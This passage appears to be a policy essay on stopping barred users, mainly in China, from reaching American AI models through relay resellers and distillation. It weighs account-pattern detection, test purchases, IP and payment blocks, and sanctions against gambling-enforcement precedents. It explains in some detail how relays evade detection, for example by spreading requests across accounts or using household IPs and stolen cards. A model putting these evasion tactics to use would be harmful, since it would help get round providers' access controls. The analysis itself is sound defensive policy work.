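Anthropic's own rules bar such subsidiaries, and the difference between the policies suggests a trade-off. OpenAI knew that some of its API customers were affiliated with Alibaba, so it could suspend them in the summer of 2026 when it suspected distillation. Anthropic refuses Alibaba altogether, and says the company used false accounts instead. Accepting known customers gives them lawful access to the model, but the provider can withdraw it. The published figures don't show which provider lost more to distillation.

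Companies can get round ownership checks by reimbursing staff for personal subscriptions, as ByteDance reportedly did. A provider could ask every subscriber who employs them, but barred users could lie, and honest customers would have to disclose something unrelated to their use of the model.

### Finding pooled accounts

Gambling offers little guidance here, because regulators can't see the accounts inside an offshore casino, whereas an AI provider can see how every account it has issued is used. SecureWorld reports that the American agencies advise providers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would normally cover, new accounts that reach their maximum use immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike at the same times.

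Honest customers can show the same signs. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are false, and its detector catches 90% of the false accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 22,500 false accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged customers are honest. Closing every flagged account would be a mistake, but asking those customers for identification would be more reasonable.

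The agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers weaker answers without telling them, so that they don't switch accounts. This could spoil the data that a rival uses for training. It would have less effect on ordinary relay customers, who already receive some degraded answers and can't easily tell. In the example above, nearly 100,000 honest customers would also get worse answers without knowing why. SecureWorld similarly points out that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether a provider is doing this to them.

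A relay operator can avoid detection by putting fewer customers on each account. Sharing a $200 monthly plan among ten people costs $20 each, but sharing it among three costs about $67 each. Detection can therefore remove much of the discount even if the relay keeps running. Some customers would give up, but a barred user who can't buy access officially might pay the $67.

Test purchases could help as well. The Gambling Commission deposits money on an unlicensed site so that Visa can find the bank behind it. An investigator could similarly buy access from a relay and send distinctive requests, and the provider could search its records for them to find the accounts that carried them. If a relay spread requests at random over 100 accounts, 100 test requests would expose about 63 of the accounts and 300 about 95. The relay's operator could replace the exposed accounts, so the provider would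 have to repeat the test. The test would have little effect on honest customers, since the provider would search only for the text of the test requests.

A relay can also move its customers from one company's models to another's. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and services that combine several models to share information about suspicious accounts. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who would organise this or how the law would protect the companies taking part. A shared list would resemble a self-exclusion register, but people would be added without asking to be. One company's mistake could shut an honest customer out of every major model, so the list would need a quick way to appeal.

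### Blocking addresses, listings and payments

When regulators blocked an unlicensed casino's address, players could often move to a copy of the site. AI providers can refuse requests from a relay's address, and Markovic reports that the security firm Team Cymru has given them the addresses it found. Of the 304 relays the firm studied closely, only 17 sent requests directly to Anthropic. The others may have served different models or forwarded requests through other addresses, such as the household connections some sellers offer. Blocking all 304 might therefore affect few of Anthropic's barred users.

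Household IP addresses are hard to block without shutting out permitted customers, because internet companies often reassign them. Blocking every known VPN would also shut out people who use one for work or privacy. For a ban on home users, blocking the AI provider's own site should stop casual users, as it does in gambling, but not people who already have a VPN.

Search engines removed most of the unlicensed gambling sites recently referred to them, but a player needed to find only one of the rest. Feldman and two co-authors report that relay sellers advertise openly on code-sharing, shopping and messaging services. China Newsweek describes many similar advertisements on Chinese short-video platforms. The United States could press an American code-sharing site to remove such advertisements, but it has far less influence over Chinese platforms.

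Sellers could move to private groups, and developers could recommend relays to each other. Removing the software that relays run on would also hurt lawful users, because companies use similar programs to manage their own AI accounts. Pages that advertise access for people in barred countries would be a better target, because their wording could be used as evidence, just as affiliates' references to the British self-exclusion register give the Gambling Commission evidence against them.

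Norway's payment ban missed many deposits because intermediaries disguised them. Customers' payments to relays are similarly hard to block. They can be made through WeChat or Alipay, according to Chainalysis, and American authorities can do little about these Chinese payment apps. But many relay operators must then pay the AI provider, and the provider and the card companies can refuse a card linked to many false accounts.

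Operators can buy more cards, use free credit or use stolen credentials that bill someone else. Stricter card checks would also catch honest customers, such as families that pay for several accounts with one card and people who use prepaid cards. A government with a home-user ban has an easier task because it can order its banks to refuse payments to a few named AI companies. It would still need to act separately against payments to relays.

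### Suppliers, hosts and the users' own government

Game studios were a promising target for gambling enforcement because they had licensed income to lose. The nearest equivalent in AI is the cloud companies that resell access to models, which also have a large lawful business to protect. If their contracts with model providers required ownership checks, they could refuse subsidiaries of barred firms. Barred firms could respond by setting up companies with less obvious owners, and the checks would mean more paperwork and delay for small start-ups.

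Enforcement against the companies that host relay servers would work less well, because the relays are spread over hundreds of networks. A host also can't easily tell a relay from a server that a company uses to manage its own AI requests. Asking hosts to inspect customers' traffic would greatly reduce those customers' privacy for a modest gain.

The users' own government can do much more. One relay operator wrote in May 2026 that police in Shanghai had detained him for 37 days over illegally obtained access to models, then released him on bail. He had returned money and expected a criminal sentence. Another operator told China Newsweek that some competitors then closed their relays.

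The same operator said his suppliers had also started requiring resellers to hold a state licence for internet services, which a company can get only if it has at least 1 million yuan of registered capital. Another operator said starting an unlicensed relay costs only 2,000 to 5,000 yuan. This evidence comes from a few people in the trade, and it doesn't show how many customers stopped using American models.

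A Shanghai criminal lawyer told the magazine that an operator with a turnover of 500,000 yuan a month and more than 10,000 users could face three to seven years in prison. Operators who live abroad run less risk, and customers can go to them instead. When a relay closes, honest customers may also lose their prepaid balances. The Shanghai operator said he couldn't repay them.

The United States can't rely on Chinese police to enforce an American restriction. China has acted against sellers of access for its own reasons, such as preventing data leaks and enforcing its rules on registering AI services, which the South China Morning Post gave as the purpose of China's 2024 action. If China approved a foreign model, or decided that its companies needed one, it might lose interest in stopping relays.

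### A lawful alternative

Sending excluded gamblers to licensed sites would defeat the purpose of the register, but an AI restriction may leave room for a substitute. A government that keeps its strongest models from a rival country may not mind if people there use weaker ones.

People seem to be turning to such substitutes. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of global token use rose from about 1% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026. Much of that rise may come from countries where American models are available, so it doesn't show how many barred users switched.

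Lower prices also weaken relays. DeepSeek permanently cut the price of one of its leading models by three quarters. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student who helped study hundreds of relays, expects resellers that compete only on price to struggle. She thinks demand will remain for services that make it easier to use and pay for many models. Lawful services in China already offer this with the model makers' authorisation.

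A substitute is less useful to people who want the best available model. In June 2026, many Chinese developers still sought American models for programming, although they could already use several domestic ones. American models held the top six places on a coding index that The Star cited. An average lag of three months can therefore matter to a programmer, even if it hardly matters to someone writing emails.

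An American provider could instead offer barred countries a limited model with fewer risks. This might draw customers away from relays if it were cheap enough to compete with them. China would also have to allow it, and the lawyer quoted by China Newsweek said there was no fully lawful way to sell foreign models such as Claude and GPT in mainland China. A limited service would bring the provider income, but it would also create accounts that people could misuse.

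### Do leaks show that controls have failed?

Qian argues that access barriers rarely stop determined users, but raise the cost of access and so create a profitable market for anyone who can lower it. The history of relays largely supports this. According to ASIS International, a US House committee report found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American AI companies tightened restrictions.

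The claim about cost is harder to assess, because relays often charge much less than the official price, but their customers get worse answers, unreliable accounts and less privacy. Free credit, shared subscriptions and stolen cards would make cheap access possible even without a ban, so part of the relay market would probably still exist. Surveying relay customers in countries where Claude is available would help show how much of the market the restrictions created.

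Like the Swedish clinic records, Qian's evidence comes mainly from people who got past the barrier, so it can't show how many gave up. Qian's argument is strongest when one successful user is enough to cause harm, and weaker when the aim is to reduce total use.

The Atlantic Council argues that controls on named companies and countries lag behind the market. It compares the problem to spyware, whose makers set up subsidiaries in other countries to escape restrictions at home. It proposes checking who owns each reseller in the chain and tracking the people behind restricted companies, so that a new company name doesn't clear their record.

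This would help most with large companies, which have known directors and costly contracts, and less with relays. Investigating the director of a spyware company may take months but stop a substantial business, whereas a relay can cost less than $1,000 to start. The best-known gap also exists partly because American law didn't forbid AI sales to the Singapore subsidiaries. A broader rule could close it, but regulators would still have to find the owners.

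The Atlantic Council suggests expanding a US rule that extends trade restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The US government had temporarily suspended that rule as part of a deal with China. Before investing in a new ownership-checking system, a company would want to know whether the rule was likely to last.

Feldman and his co-authors argue that Washington already has the tools to go after resellers. Other writers have identified several tools it could use against companies that distil American models. Just Security recommends a phased approach using the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies and new sanctions under emergency powers. These measures could hurt a large Chinese company that needs American suppliers, foreign banks or customers abroad. A reseller who works from a Beijing office and takes yuan has much less to lose, like an offshore casino with no assets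 in Sweden.

The legal basis for enforcement matters too. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department's June order covered Anthropic's models themselves, not particular answers. In principle, the department could have added the models to its list of controlled items instead. Until the law on remote access is clearer, prosecutors may find it easier to charge resellers with using stolen cards or credentials than with violating export controls.

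Sanctions also leave demand in place. An article in Lawfare argues that export listings, sanctions and prosecutions can't affect the incentives behind China's open-source AI development, such as Beijing's vouchers for computing power. That is a fair point, but threatening a cloud company with these measures can still close a route to American models, even if Chinese developers still want to use them.

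Supporters of chip controls also argue that leakage doesn't prove the controls have failed. Speakers at an FDD Action briefing said that Beijing wouldn't need black markets if it could buy chips openly, and that Congress should judge controls by the friction and time they create. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that one smuggling case alone involved $2.5 billion of servers. At the briefing's price of about $35,000 for an advanced chip, that would buy roughly 71,000 chips, or 1.4% of the approximately five million of Nvidia's most advanced type shipped in 2025, so a leak worth billions can still be small compared with the market.

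Smuggling shows that a restriction hinders someone, but not that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The use of relays is even weaker evidence, because people also use them to save money. AI answers also differ from chips because a company can copy the data it collected from a model and use it repeatedly, while a smuggled chip can do only so much work at a time. A small leak could therefore help train a model that anyone may download.

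Delay is still a useful way to judge restrictions on AI access. If a restriction keeps attackers from using a model for a month, defenders can use that month to repair software. The delay has little value if defenders don't use the time, or if a determined attacker gets access on the first day.
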